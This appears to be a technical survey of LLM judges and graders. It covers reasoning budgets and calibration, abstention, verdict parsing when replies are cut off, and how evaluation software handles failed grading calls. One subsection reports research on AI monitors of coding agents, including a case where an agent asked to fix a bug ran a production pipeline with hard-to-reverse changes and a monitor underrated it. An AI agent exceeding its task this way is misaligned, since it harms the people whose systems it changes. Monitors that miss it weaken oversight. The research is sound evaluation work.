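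The model did not have to report how sure it was of its guess, so it could have guessed "high confidence" while being very unsure that this was the right label. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can detect its own errors. It may still matter for judges that assign scores, because they also choose a level on a scale, and the model in this study chose higher levels with extra thinking.

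Accuracy didn't improve steadily either. It was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with 64 to 192 thinking tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Web search raised the best figure to 88.3%. Some of that gain may have come from finding the published labels, but the result fits the earlier evidence that reasoning can't replace a missing source.

Yoon and colleagues came closest to testing how a forced stop affects confidence, using factual questions. They cut the full reasoning of several 32-billion-parameter models at every tenth of its length. At each cut, they had the model give an answer and a confidence band, such as "almost certain" for 0.9 to 1.0. Models trained for long reasoning became better calibrated as more of their reasoning was kept. Models without that training didn't, and the calibration of some got worse.

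The results for one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on the trivia set TriviaQA show what can be lost:

| Reasoning kept | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Only the direct argument for the final answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing all the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 3 points but more than tripled the calibration error. If graders behave the same way, a team could test a smaller budget, find accuracy almost unchanged, and keep using a confidence threshold that no longer works.

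The middle row helps explain why. For that test, GPT-4.1 removed the passages in which the model considered other answers or went back on a step. Accuracy stayed the same, but calibration became as poor as with no reasoning. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence had much less effect. Good calibration apparently depends on the model considering that it might be wrong. It often does this after finding its first answer, so an early cut can remove this reconsideration while leaving the answer in place.

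The position of the cut also matters. In one example, the model was asked who set up the council of 500 in ancient Athens, and its answer was "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, dropped when it considered Pericles, and rose again after it ruled him out. A cut while it was considering Pericles would have produced the same correct answer with lower confidence.

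The two studies that measured a model's confidence in its own answers both found less overconfidence with full reasoning than with none. Llama-3.1-8B isn't trained for long reasoning, and Yoon and colleagues found that such models don't reliably become better calibrated as they write more. That could explain why Llama's overconfidence stopped shrinking after two or three sentences of reasoning.

Calibration also depends on how a model is asked for its confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 when it chose from named bands and 0.184 when it wrote a number directly, which is how Hiremath and Hiremath's model reported its confidence.

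Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait," to models' reasoning to make them continue, but this didn't reliably improve calibration, so more tokens alone aren't enough. A grader trained for reasoning is probably more overconfident when cut off early than when it finishes, but this is an inference from 2025 models answering trivia questions. The lock-in that Hiremath and Hiremath describe may still occur on items where the first idea is a tempting mistake.

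### Coding-agent monitors with thinking on and off

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is about graders, but it uses "calibration" in yet another sense. Apollo, an AI safety organization, had 16 models act as monitors and rate, from 1 to 10, the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions. An AI editor had inserted the failures, such as leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions. The monitors gave no confidence estimates, and a monitor counted as well calibrated if its scores were close to a reference score produced jointly by several models that had been told about the inserted failure.

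Turning on a high level of thinking raised the smaller models' rank correlation with the reference scores, where 1 means the same order, by 0.06 to 0.09. The strongest models barely changed, with Claude Opus 4.8 gaining 0.012. Apollo Research suggests that the required written rationale already provided most of the benefit of thinking. The monitors typically gave their first score 60% to 80% of the way through the reply, so they had room to reason first even with thinking off. A team that turns off thinking and also asks for a score without a rationale may lose more than these results suggest.

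Disagreement between repeated runs may also indicate an unreliable verdict, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all the runs share. Asking the same monitor again barely brought most models' scores closer to the reference, because repetition averages out random noise but leaves the model's bias in place. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, making changes that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, partly because the pipeline had finished without errors. If a monitor consistently excuses such cases, its repeated scores will be similar even though they are too low. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better, since their biases partly offset each other.

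### When a grader may decline to decide

A team can also give its grader a label for cases it can't decide. In Shah and colleagues' test with incomplete records, three of the four judges rarely used one. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied the same tendency in judges that checked factual claims against evidence collected by human annotators. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient.

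The table shows how often each judge picked a side when the dataset's label said it shouldn't.

| Judge | Conflicting evidence (150 claims) | Insufficient evidence (35 claims) | Conflicting evidence, with minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |

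The first two columns come from a prompt that strongly favored the "conflicting" label. It listed when to use the label, included an instruction not to force mixed evidence into a verdict, and gave three worked examples. When the prompt gave only the label names and a short definition of each, all four judges picked a side on most of the conflicting claims. A team can reduce the problem considerably by explaining the label well.

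The cases with insufficient evidence are closer to what a grader sees when its input is truncated. There were only 35, so the differences between judges are uncertain. On a second, artificially constructed dataset, the judges picked a side on 38% to 48% of the 50 claims with insufficient evidence.

Some of these verdicts may be defensible. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, they agreed on only half of the labels and never both considered a claim conflicting. Xu therefore treats the rates as disagreement with the dataset's labels, which no one has independently confirmed.

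Stated confidence didn't separate bad verdicts from good ones well enough to be useful. A panel of three older judges wrongly picked a side on 28 conflicting claims with a mean confidence of 90.2%, compared with 93.3% when it correctly picked a side. Accepting only verdicts with at least 90% confidence would still have let 16 of the 28 through. In one of the 28, the panel answered "refutes" at 96% confidence to the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods.

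The same panel was well calibrated on claims where the evidence pointed one way, with an ECE of 0.07. A calibration check on ordinary items therefore can't show how confident a judge will be on items it should decline to decide.

### Detecting the problem and answering anyway

The judges could often detect the conflict. Xu asked each one, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained both material support for the claim and material evidence against it, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On claims where they had rightly picked a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a check of whether the method worked for them, so their results are inconclusive.

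This doesn't prove that the judges had noticed the conflict when they gave their verdicts, since the new question pointed them toward it. In a further test, the judges had to list the evidence for and against each claim before deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra then picked a side on 18% of the conflicting claims, down from 29%, but it also called one-sided evidence conflicting 20% of the time, up from 9%. In 18 of the 27 cases where it still picked a side, its list included evidence against its verdict.

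Question-answering studies have found similar behavior. Xu cites work by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in which larger models could point out that a fact might have changed but did not account for this in their answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should decline, such as those with a necessary detail missing or a false premise. Larger models did little better, and training for reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at declining.

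That result is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves calibration, because their questions all had answers. A model can learn to judge which of its answers are likely to be right without learning to recognize when a question has no answer. A grader that has lost part of its evidence may need the second ability more.

### Why the verdict token's probability is a poor alarm

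Some services report the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. If a judge wrote "refutes" with a probability of 0.55, its verdict would seem uncertain, so a team might use this number as a warning sign that doesn't rely on the judge's self-report.

Xu tried this with gpt-oss-120b, which wrote a short explanation and then its verdict. Across 279 replies, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. The judge wrongly picked a side on 57 conflicting claims in this run, and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens for any of them.

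The judge writes its explanation before its verdict, and by the end the explanation usually determines the verdict. If the judge has just written that the evidence refutes the claim, the next label is almost certain to be "refutes". The label's token probability then measures how predictable the verdict is given the explanation. It can be near 1 even if the evidence was unclear or the judge compared other labels earlier in the explanation.

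Xu also asked for a single letter as the whole answer, but this didn't help. The most likely alternatives were punctuation marks and fragments of text, and the letters for the other verdicts had probabilities below one in a billion.

If a judge's reasoning is cut off before it has written any conclusion, there is no conclusion for the verdict token to repeat, so the token's probability could reflect real uncertainty. Li and Wagle's "Thinking Jev" chooses its answers from such probabilities, so a team could use a similar setup to check whether they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The check should separate reasoning that had already named a provisional answer from reasoning that hadn't, because a provisional answer could make the verdict as predictable as a finished explanation does.

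## When the verdict is cut off or misread

When a judge's reply is cut off, the parser may find no verdict or misread another word as one. Which happens depends largely on how strict the parser is.

### One reply under three parsers

Suppose a judge grades the coding session from the first section, in which the agent overwrote a protected file. Its instructions ask for JSON, a common format for labeled data, with an explanation followed by a grade. The complete reply, invented for this example, is 200 characters long:

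```
{"explanation": "The fix is correct and the tests pass. If the agent had asked first, GRADE: CORRECT. But it overwrote a protected file without permission, so it does not pass.", "grade": "INCORRECT"}
```

One parser looks for the label "grade" followed by CORRECT or INCORRECT and takes the last match, much as Inspect does. Another takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. A third, strict parser accepts only a complete JSON object that has both fields and an allowed grade. Real output limits count tokens, but this example counts characters because they are easier to follow.

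| Reply stops at | Last labeled grade | Any keyword | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% ("...had asked f") | No verdict | CORRECT | No verdict |
| 80% ("...without permission, so i") | CORRECT | CORRECT | No verdict |
| 99% (closing quotation mark and brace missing) | INCORRECT | INCORRECT | No verdict |
| 100% | INCORRECT | INCORRECT | INCORRECT |

When the reply is cut off at 80%, the judge has already written that the agent overwrote the file without permission, but two of the parsers record a pass. At 99%, those two are right, and the strict parser discards a readable grade. If the reply lost one more character, its last word would be "INCORREC", and both lenient parsers would again use the earlier "CORRECT".

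The strict parser loses more verdicts, but a team can count those losses. The lenient parsers turn some of them into silent failures.

### Verdicts lost at the limit

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often a judge's verdict changes when it compares the same two answers again. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged pairs of answers to 80 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, ten times in each order. It could write up to 4,096 tokens per reply, and a parser searched the free text for the verdict. About 24% of the verdicts were missing because the reply reached the limit before stating one. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost none under the same limit.

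The limit was not especially tight, since an explanation for this prompt normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the overlong replies to repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same passage until something stops it. The judge's reasoning budget of 128 tokens, the lowest the model accepts, likely triggered the loops. A normal budget would probably have prevented most of them, so the 24% doesn't describe Gemini in ordinary use.

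For the main study, Ayyagari switched to structured output, where the service restricts the model to tokens that fit a schema. The schema required an explanation and then a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie". The losses fell to about 0%, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every benchmark.

The schema alone can't explain this improvement, because it would still allow a loop inside the explanation field that runs to the limit and leaves the JSON incomplete. Ayyagari therefore suspects that the restricted generation also steered the model away from loops, which may not happen with another judge. A judge that writes a long but sensible explanation can still reach the limit before the verdict field.

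Asking for a format in the prompt is less reliable than enforcing it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested whether judges followed such requests, regardless of whether their verdicts were right. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets or included a JSON object somewhere in the reply. Only a few consistently returned only JSON, and results were inconsistent when the prompt told models to put the verdict at the end. A parser that accepts only pure JSON would lose many finished verdicts from these models.

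### Unfinished replies that still parse

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, had the opposite problem. Their judges read a competition math problem and ten candidates, then picked the candidate that called for the same technique. One version of the prompt asked the judge to reason step by step, consider all ten candidates in turn, and finish with "FINAL ANSWER:" and a number. With this prompt, 63.3% of 2,000 replies from GLM-5.2 hit the token limit mid-reasoning, but the parser still got an answer from them. A lenient parser could mistake a candidate's number in the reasoning for the judge's choice. Rashid and Kellis excluded the whole condition.

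The parse rate, the share of replies from which the parser gets a verdict, could not have revealed this problem. It combines two groups:

```
parse rate = f × (share of finished replies that parse)
           + (1 − f) × (share of cut-off replies that parse)
```

Here f is the share of replies that finished. If the parser finds something in every reply, the parse rate is 100% whether f is 1 or 0.37. A similar gap appeared in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the routing study mentioned earlier. The output limit cut off 65% of answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but the parser failed on only 5.4% to 12.4%, depending on the model, so most of the cut-off answers must have parsed.

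The stop reason separates the two groups, but only if the software saves it. The data released with *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) had no stop reasons or token counts. The software had also shortened each saved answer to between 200 and 500 characters, so an answer that broke off might have been complete when the model wrote it. It took a new run to find out how many replies the limit had cut off.

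Empty replies are easier to spot, and they give a parser nothing to misread. Rashid and Kellis tried DeepSeek-V4-Flash as another judge and found it still reasoning on a single query after 24,000 tokens and 227 seconds, with no visible output. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, reports that two Qwen models used all 32,768 tokens on reasoning in 17 replies and gave no labels. Even a very large token limit therefore doesn't guarantee a verdict.

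How often replies hit the limit varies greatly with the prompt and the judge. When Rashid and Kellis asked for only the candidate's number, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 2,354 calls with 0.1% to 0.9% of replies truncated. A reply that is only a number contains almost no text for a limit to cut off. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this format by default for seven judges that scored answers from 1 to 10, after finding that the study's main results about bias held with and without written reasoning.

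### A parser that falls back to guessing

SLMJury studies small judges under limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. Its parser tries six rules in order and stops at the first one that matches. If that rule matches several times, the parser uses the last match.

| Level | What the parser looks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | A boxed verdict, the format requested at 8,192 tokens |
| 2 | CORRECT or INCORRECT in bold |
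| 3 | A labeled verdict, such as "verdict: incorrect" |
| 4 | A reply, first line or first word that starts with "correct" or "incorrect" |
| 5 | A sentence such as "the solution is incorrect" |
| 6 | The last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text |

If none of these matches, the verdict is "undefined".

The early levels look for text that a judge normally writes when it gives a verdict, but the later ones can match text from the middle of its reasoning. Suppose a judge hits its limit after writing "Now I need to check whether the last step is correct". Level 6 records that the answer is correct, although the judge has not yet done the check. It would do the same with "this is not correct", because it searches only for the word "correct". Level 4 would similarly pass a reply that begins "Correct answer: 42. The student wrote 24" and then breaks off.

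At 8,192 tokens, most verdicts came from level 1, so the fallback probably had little effect on the accuracy figures given earlier. At 10 tokens, most came from levels 4 to 6, which is reasonable for judges told to reply with one word. Relying on those levels would be much riskier for models that always reason first, because a reply cut off after "Let me check whether this answer is correct" could be misread as a verdict of "correct". Laddha and colleagues left those models out of the 10-token test.

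Thirteen of the 16 judges had parse rates above 99% at 8,192 tokens, and the other three were between 95% and 98.3%. A level-6 match counts the same as a boxed verdict in those rates, so a team using this parser should record which level produced each verdict.

As a last resort, SLMJury's parser for scores from 1 to 5 similarly takes the last standalone whole number in that range. If a judge's reply stops after "The summary leaves out 2", the parser records a score of 2.

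### Misreading a complete reply

A parser can also misread a finished verdict. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) examined whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled each conversation CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR according to the model's final answer. The first 200 verdicts were 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. They also gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters 100% accuracy on its initial answers to trivia questions.

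Aamir and Bin Adil knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer. Their parser looked for "CORRECT" first, and because "INCORRECT" contains that string, it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. Since they had saved the transcripts, they only had to repeat the grading.

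The bug was easy to notice because it removed an entire category. A bug that misread 5% of the verdicts would have left a believable distribution, and the parse rate would have been 100% in both cases.

Strict patterns have the opposite weakness. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked models whether C or C++ code contained a security vulnerability and told them to start with the line "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". One model, Ministral-3-8B, put the verdict word in bold, and the parser missed its verdict on 14.1% of the functions. A parser that tolerated the formatting missed 0.5%. With that parser, the model's score, the share of cases in which it flagged the vulnerable code and cleared the repaired version, rose from 0.083 to 0.114.

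### Using a second model as the parser

Some teams give the grader's text to another language model and ask it what the verdict was. This model can recognize unusual wording that a fixed pattern would miss, but it may supply a verdict when the text contains none.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested three such extraction models on the output of 68 vulnerability checkers. When an analysis had a verdict line, the extraction models' median agreement with it was between 96.8% and 99.9%. Each model also received about 5,200 analyses without a verdict line. The models answered "vulnerable" for 44% to 57% of these and "not vulnerable" for 43% to 55%, and declined to answer for only 0.2% to 0.3%.

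Some of these answers were legitimate, because a few checkers stated their conclusions in another format. One wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable" for 27% of the functions, and only an extraction model could recover those verdicts. But another extraction model, Grok-4.3, received 86 empty outputs and answered "not vulnerable" for all of them.

The instructions explain much of this. The extraction model had to answer "true" or "false" to whether the analysis concluded that the code was vulnerable. For an empty text, "false" is literally right, since the analysis concluded nothing, but the software then records the code as not vulnerable even though no model has assessed it. A third option, such as "no verdict", would let the extraction model report that the analysis reached no conclusion, although the judges in Shah and colleagues' tests often ignored a similar option.

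Across all 68 checkers, replacing the parser with an extraction model changed the median score by only 0.001. A team that looks only at the median could easily miss the damage, which is concentrated in outputs that have no verdict or contradict their own verdict line.

### Cut-off answers and disagreement between judges

Ayyagari also limited each answer being compared to 2,048 tokens. This cut off about 13% of the answers on Arena-Hard but very few on AlpacaEval 2, where answers are usually shorter. Each judge's verdicts produced a ranking of the same ten models. The table shows how well these rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

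| Pair of judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

A tau of 0.64 means the two judges put about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Part of the lower agreement on Arena-Hard may come from judges treating unfinished answers differently. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, and Ayyagari did not repeat the test with longer answers, so the size of this effect is unknown. The first pair of judges agreed equally well on both benchmarks, which suggests that any such effect depends on the judges.

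The same uncertainty affects one apparent case of favoritism. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked its own answers on Arena-Hard above those of Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen's higher. Gemini may be biased toward its own writing, or it may penalize cut-off answers differently from the other judges.

Math answers leave less room for disagreement, since a grader can check whether the answer reached the right value. In a separate experiment, Rashid and Kellis had a model solve 210 competition problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Their main grader passed 144 of the 146 answers that finished and only 2 of the 64 that didn't, so the 69.5% accuracy mostly measured whether the solution fit within the limit. A judge comparing two open-ended answers has no correct value to check against, so its verdict depends on how much weight it gives a missing ending.

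### Verdict first or reasoning first

If a judge writes its verdict before its explanation, an output limit can cut off only the explanation. But written reasoning can't improve a verdict that comes before it.

Studies disagree about how much it matters whether a judge explains itself before giving a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that normally explain themselves first by asking them for only a verdict. Most became less consistent. On harder comparisons, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed level or improved slightly. The test measured whether a judge's verdicts were consistent with each other, so it can't show how many were right.

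Two other studies measured how the order affects accuracy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that putting the verdict before the critique was the most accurate format in five of eight settings, and that in seven the critique matched the verdict better than it did in the reverse order. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), which tested simple fact-checking, Llama 3.1 8B was right 69.7% of the time with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. The best order probably depends on how much the judge has to work out, as the best reasoning budget did.

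Software can also force an early verdict by taking whichever allowed label has the highest probability as the first token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this on judges that compared two responses. When three Qwen3 judges replied normally, they began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the forced verdict mostly favored whichever response came first in the prompt. When the two responses swapped places, the forced verdict switched to the other response 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge replied normally.

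Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so it barely revealed the problem. A team that checked only accuracy would probably keep using the forced verdicts, while one that measured position bias would blame the judge for a flaw in how the software read its output. Even judges that started with a verdict went on to favor the other response in their reasoning on up to 5.5% of pairs.

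Reasoning models can avoid the tradeoff by thinking before the visible reply and then putting the verdict on its first line, as Martin and Roger's monitors did. But the output limit still has to cover the thinking. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked for the verdict first, but with a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3% of its replies, most likely because reasoning had used up the tokens. This fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and to zero at 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still had no verdict line in 11% of replies at 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached even the 32,768-token limit in 10% of its replies.

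## What software does when a grading call fails or times out

When a grading call returns no verdict, the software still has to handle the item. The developer has usually decided how in advance, often in a line or two of error-handling code. After a timeout, that code can mark the item wrong, drop it from the test set or abort the run. A live monitor has less time to recover because an agent or a person is waiting for its verdict.

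### Six responses to a missing verdict

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the call | The cause was temporary, such as a network fault | The same limit stops the next call too, and the delay grows |
| Drop the item | The failure had nothing to do with the item | The test set shrinks without readers knowing |
| Record a zero | The model being tested caused the failure | The model loses points for the grader's fault |
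| Record a tie | Rarely, because a tie means that a judge found two answers equally good | Each model gets half a win that no judge awarded |
| Mark it unscored | The grader failed, and the team wants to keep count | Later code drops the mark when it averages |
| Stop the run | The failure suggests that the whole setup is broken | One bad call holds up hours of work |

Retrying works well for network faults but less well for the limits described in earlier sections. A prompt that is too long fails every time, and a reply that reached its output limit will often reach it again. Raising the limit for the retry may produce a verdict, but it gives the judge more room to reason on retried items than on others.

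Scoring a failed grading call as 0 is convenient because the rest of the software needs no special case for it. For example, Im's tau2-bench study counted unreadable verdicts as fails, and Fetanat's study of judged code scored network failures as 0.

### Inspect's three outcomes

In Inspect, the code that grades an item is called a scorer. UK AISI's policy gives it three ways to finish:

- **A verdict** counts in the average, whether it is good or bad.
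- **An error** means that scoring itself broke down, for example because the grader's service was unreachable. The scorer gives no score, and the run's settings determine what happens next.
- **An unscored result** means that the scorer ran to the end but obtained no verdict. Inspect stores the value NaN ("not a number") and leaves it out of the average.

When a judge replies but the parser finds no grade, Inspect marks the item unscored with the reason "grader_failed" and keeps the judge's full reply. The rules are stricter for the model being tested, and treat following the required answer format as part of its task. If the model ignores that format, Inspect's standard answer-extraction scorers mark the answer incorrect. An empty answer also counts as 0 by default.

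According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a scorer can return nothing when an item is outside its scope, such as an essay question given to a scorer that runs code tests. The count of unscored items excludes these, so a developer whose scorer returns nothing after a failed judge call would hide the failure from that count.

UK AISI illustrates the policy with four items:

| Item | What happened | Value | Counts in the average |
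|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | None | No |
| 4 | No readable grade from the judge | NaN | No |

If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, with two items scored and one unscored. It records the error on item 3 separately.

The accuracy could also be 1/3. Suppose item 3 had failed earlier, while the tested model was still working on it, and the team had turned on the "score_on_error" setting. Inspect would then grade the model's partial work. If the scorer found that work incorrect, the average would include a third item with a value of 0. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect grades partial work only after any retries have run out.

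### A timeout and a cut-off reply in Inspect

A judge hitting its token limit affects an Inspect run very differently from a judge timing out. If the token limit cuts off the judge's reply before the grade, Inspect leaves the item unscored and continues the run. It doesn't call the judge again, because it treats scoring as having finished normally.

If a grading call times out, Inspect follows the grader model's retry policy. If the retries fail, the exception becomes a scoring error, and by default the first error stops the whole run. A team can instead allow a set number of errors or ignore them all. The default makes a timeout hard to miss, but a team with a large test set and an unreliable grader has a strong reason to ignore errors instead.

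Inspect can also retry the whole item after an error, though UK AISI's command reference *inspect eval-retry* lists this as off by default. When it is on, a retry may repeat the tested model's work as well as the judge's, so the judge may receive a different answer from the one it timed out on. If long answers cause most of the timeouts, retries could favor shorter answers. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in version 0.3.287, released on October 31, that makes these retries resume from the latest checkpoint, so a run that saves checkpoints may repeat less of the model's work.

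None of these settings helps when the parser finds a stray grade in a cut-off reply, because Inspect gets what looks like an ordinary verdict.

### Panels and repeated attempts

Inspect can use several judges and take the majority grade. A grade wins only if more than half of the panel gives it, and a judge that returns no readable grade still counts as part of the panel. With three judges, if one fails, the other two must give the same grade, and if two fail, the item is unscored.

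This rule prevents one judge from deciding the panel's grade when the others fail. UK AISI still offers the earlier rule, which picks the most common grade. Under that rule, if one judge fails and the other two disagree, the order in which the team listed the judges can determine the result.

A panel of judges can also reduce the number of items left unscored. If each judge fails on 10% of items, independently of the others, a single judge leaves 10% unscored, while at least two judges in a panel of three fail on only 2.8%. The panel also loses items where one judge fails and the other two disagree. The benefit shrinks if the same long transcripts cause all three judges to fail.

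Repeated attempts can hide grading failures. Inspect can run each item several times (it calls these runs "epochs"), and by default it averages the scores for each item before calculating the final results. If an item runs twice, and one attempt is correct but the judge fails on the other, the average is 1.0 and Inspect counts the item as scored.

Suppose a team runs each of 100 items twice, and the judge fails on one of the two attempts for 40 items. A fifth of the 200 verdicts are missing, but the summary shows 100 scored items and 0 unscored. The failures remain in the records of the individual attempts, so the team has to count them there. The combined score can also omit the reason for a failure when the attempts have different reasons.

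### NeMo Evaluator and Ragas

NeMo Evaluator, NVIDIA's evaluation software, sorts failures into seven categories. NVIDIA's *Scoring* lists how the software recognizes each one:

| Category | How the software recognizes it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | An error code set by the software that runs the task |
| Solve timeout | A code set when an agent exceeds its time allowance |
| Timeout | The model's error message contains "timeout" |
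| Rate limit | The error message contains "429" or "rate" |
| Refusal | The response contains "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" |
| Empty | The response has no text |
| Format error | The response has text, but the software can't extract an answer |

A report with these categories is more useful than a single failure count, but assigning them by matching words can cause errors. If the software looks for "rate" anywhere in the message, "failed to generate a response" would count as a rate-limit error, because "generate" contains "rate". Similarly, a helpful answer that begins "I'm sorry to hear that" could count as a refusal.

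None of the seven categories is specifically for the judge. When an item needs a judge, the first scoring step marks it incorrect and flags it for judging. A later step collects the flagged items, calls the judge and updates their scores. If the judge call failed and nothing updated the item, it would presumably stay marked incorrect. NVIDIA doesn't specify what happens in that case, but a team can find out by giving the software a judge address that never responds.

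Ragas, a library often used to evaluate systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, leaves timeouts to the software that connects to the judge. Ragas' *Customize Timeouts and Rate Limits* gives defaults of 600 seconds per request and two retries, so a request that hangs on all three attempts can delay an item for 30 minutes. One example in the document shortens the timeout to 60 seconds and allows five retries. A judge that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 3,000 tokens before each timeout, which is enough for a short explanation but far below the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI suggests reserving for reasoning models.

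An older way of configuring Ragas defaults to a 180-second timeout and ten retries. It is scheduled for deprecation in version 0.4 and removal in version 1.0. A team that switches to the newer way and keeps its defaults gets a longer timeout and fewer retries, so which items receive a verdict may change even if the judge stays the same.

### Failures in 50 public repositories

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 public code repositories handled failures, using their code as of April 2026. The sample included agent benchmarks, evaluation libraries and training frameworks. None reported, alongside the main score, how many runs had failed, hit an error or been skipped.

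Masters and colleagues rated each repository from 0 to 3:

| Rating | What it means | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A failure changes the number that a paper would cite | 11 |
| 2 | Failures go missing or change value, and a reader can't tell from the published results | 31 |
| 1 | The software logs failures but leaves them out of the average without counting them by type | 9 |
| 0 | The software reports all failures alongside the scores | 0 |

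The entries add up to 51 because one repository, simple-evals, handles failures in two different ways and appears twice.

The audit also shows how differently software can treat the same event, a reply from a judge that the parser can't read:

| Software | What happens to the item |
|---|---|
| ms-swift, for training models | The answer gets a reward of 0.0 |
| promptfoo, for testing prompts | The answer fails with a score of 0 |
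| OpenAI Evals | The answer gets the lowest score on the scale |
| simple-evals, on the SimpleQA test | The item becomes "not attempted", which removes it from the reported accuracy |
| FastChat, on the MT-Bench test | The item gets a score of −1, and later code removes it before averaging |
| VisualWebArena, for web agents | An error removes the whole task from the results |
| Ragas | The item gets the value NaN and drops out of the average |

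FastChat records a failed grading call as a score that no judge could award, so a team could still count the failures at that point. But the code that calculates the averages then discards these scores without reporting how many there were.

Programs also handle timeouts differently, though not all of these cases involve a judge. The training library verl turns some reward timeouts into scores of 0.0, while AgentBoard, a benchmark for agents, records timeouts in an error file and adds nothing to its list of scores. Trinity-RFT, another training library, marks a timed-out task as failed, but the code that collects the results never checks that mark. OpenAI Evals sets no limit on retries for some temporary errors, so it could retry indefinitely if the fault persists.

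Masters and colleagues chose the repositories to cover different kinds of software, so their counts don't estimate how common these practices are elsewhere. The ratings also don't distinguish dropping an item from scoring it 0. The paper describes the 31 entries rated 2 as dropping failures, but one of them, promptfoo, records a 0.

Inspect received a 1 because it gives no count of failures by type when a team lets a run continue past errors. Its current documentation describes separate counts of scored and unscored items, but an item with an error still appears only in its own record.

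### Deciding who caused the failure

The choice between recording a zero and dropping the item often depends on what caused the failure. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit rule. Its benchmark has 160 accounting tasks, and each of nine models attempts every task eight times. A language model judges the answers against criteria written by accountants.

Benchek and colleagues give a run zero on every criterion if it fails because of the model, such as when the model returns an empty or malformed answer or uses up its budget without submitting anything. They exclude a run from every metric if something outside the model's control fails, such as the provider's service. Some tasks therefore have fewer than eight scored runs, and comparisons between two models cover 156 to 160 tasks.

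The zero is easier to justify because the software shows each model at every step how many tokens and steps remain. A model that reaches the token limit also gets one more turn to submit its answer.

Some failures are still hard to assign:

- **A long run ends in a provider error.** The provider's service failed, but the model may have exposed itself to the failure by working for so long. Average run times ranged from about 12 minutes for Kimi-K2.7-Code to 81 minutes for Muse-Spark-1.1. If faults occurred at a constant rate, the slower model would meet about seven times as many per run.
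- **A provider's safety filter blocks the answer.** This is an outside failure if the team is testing the model, but not if it is testing the service that customers receive.
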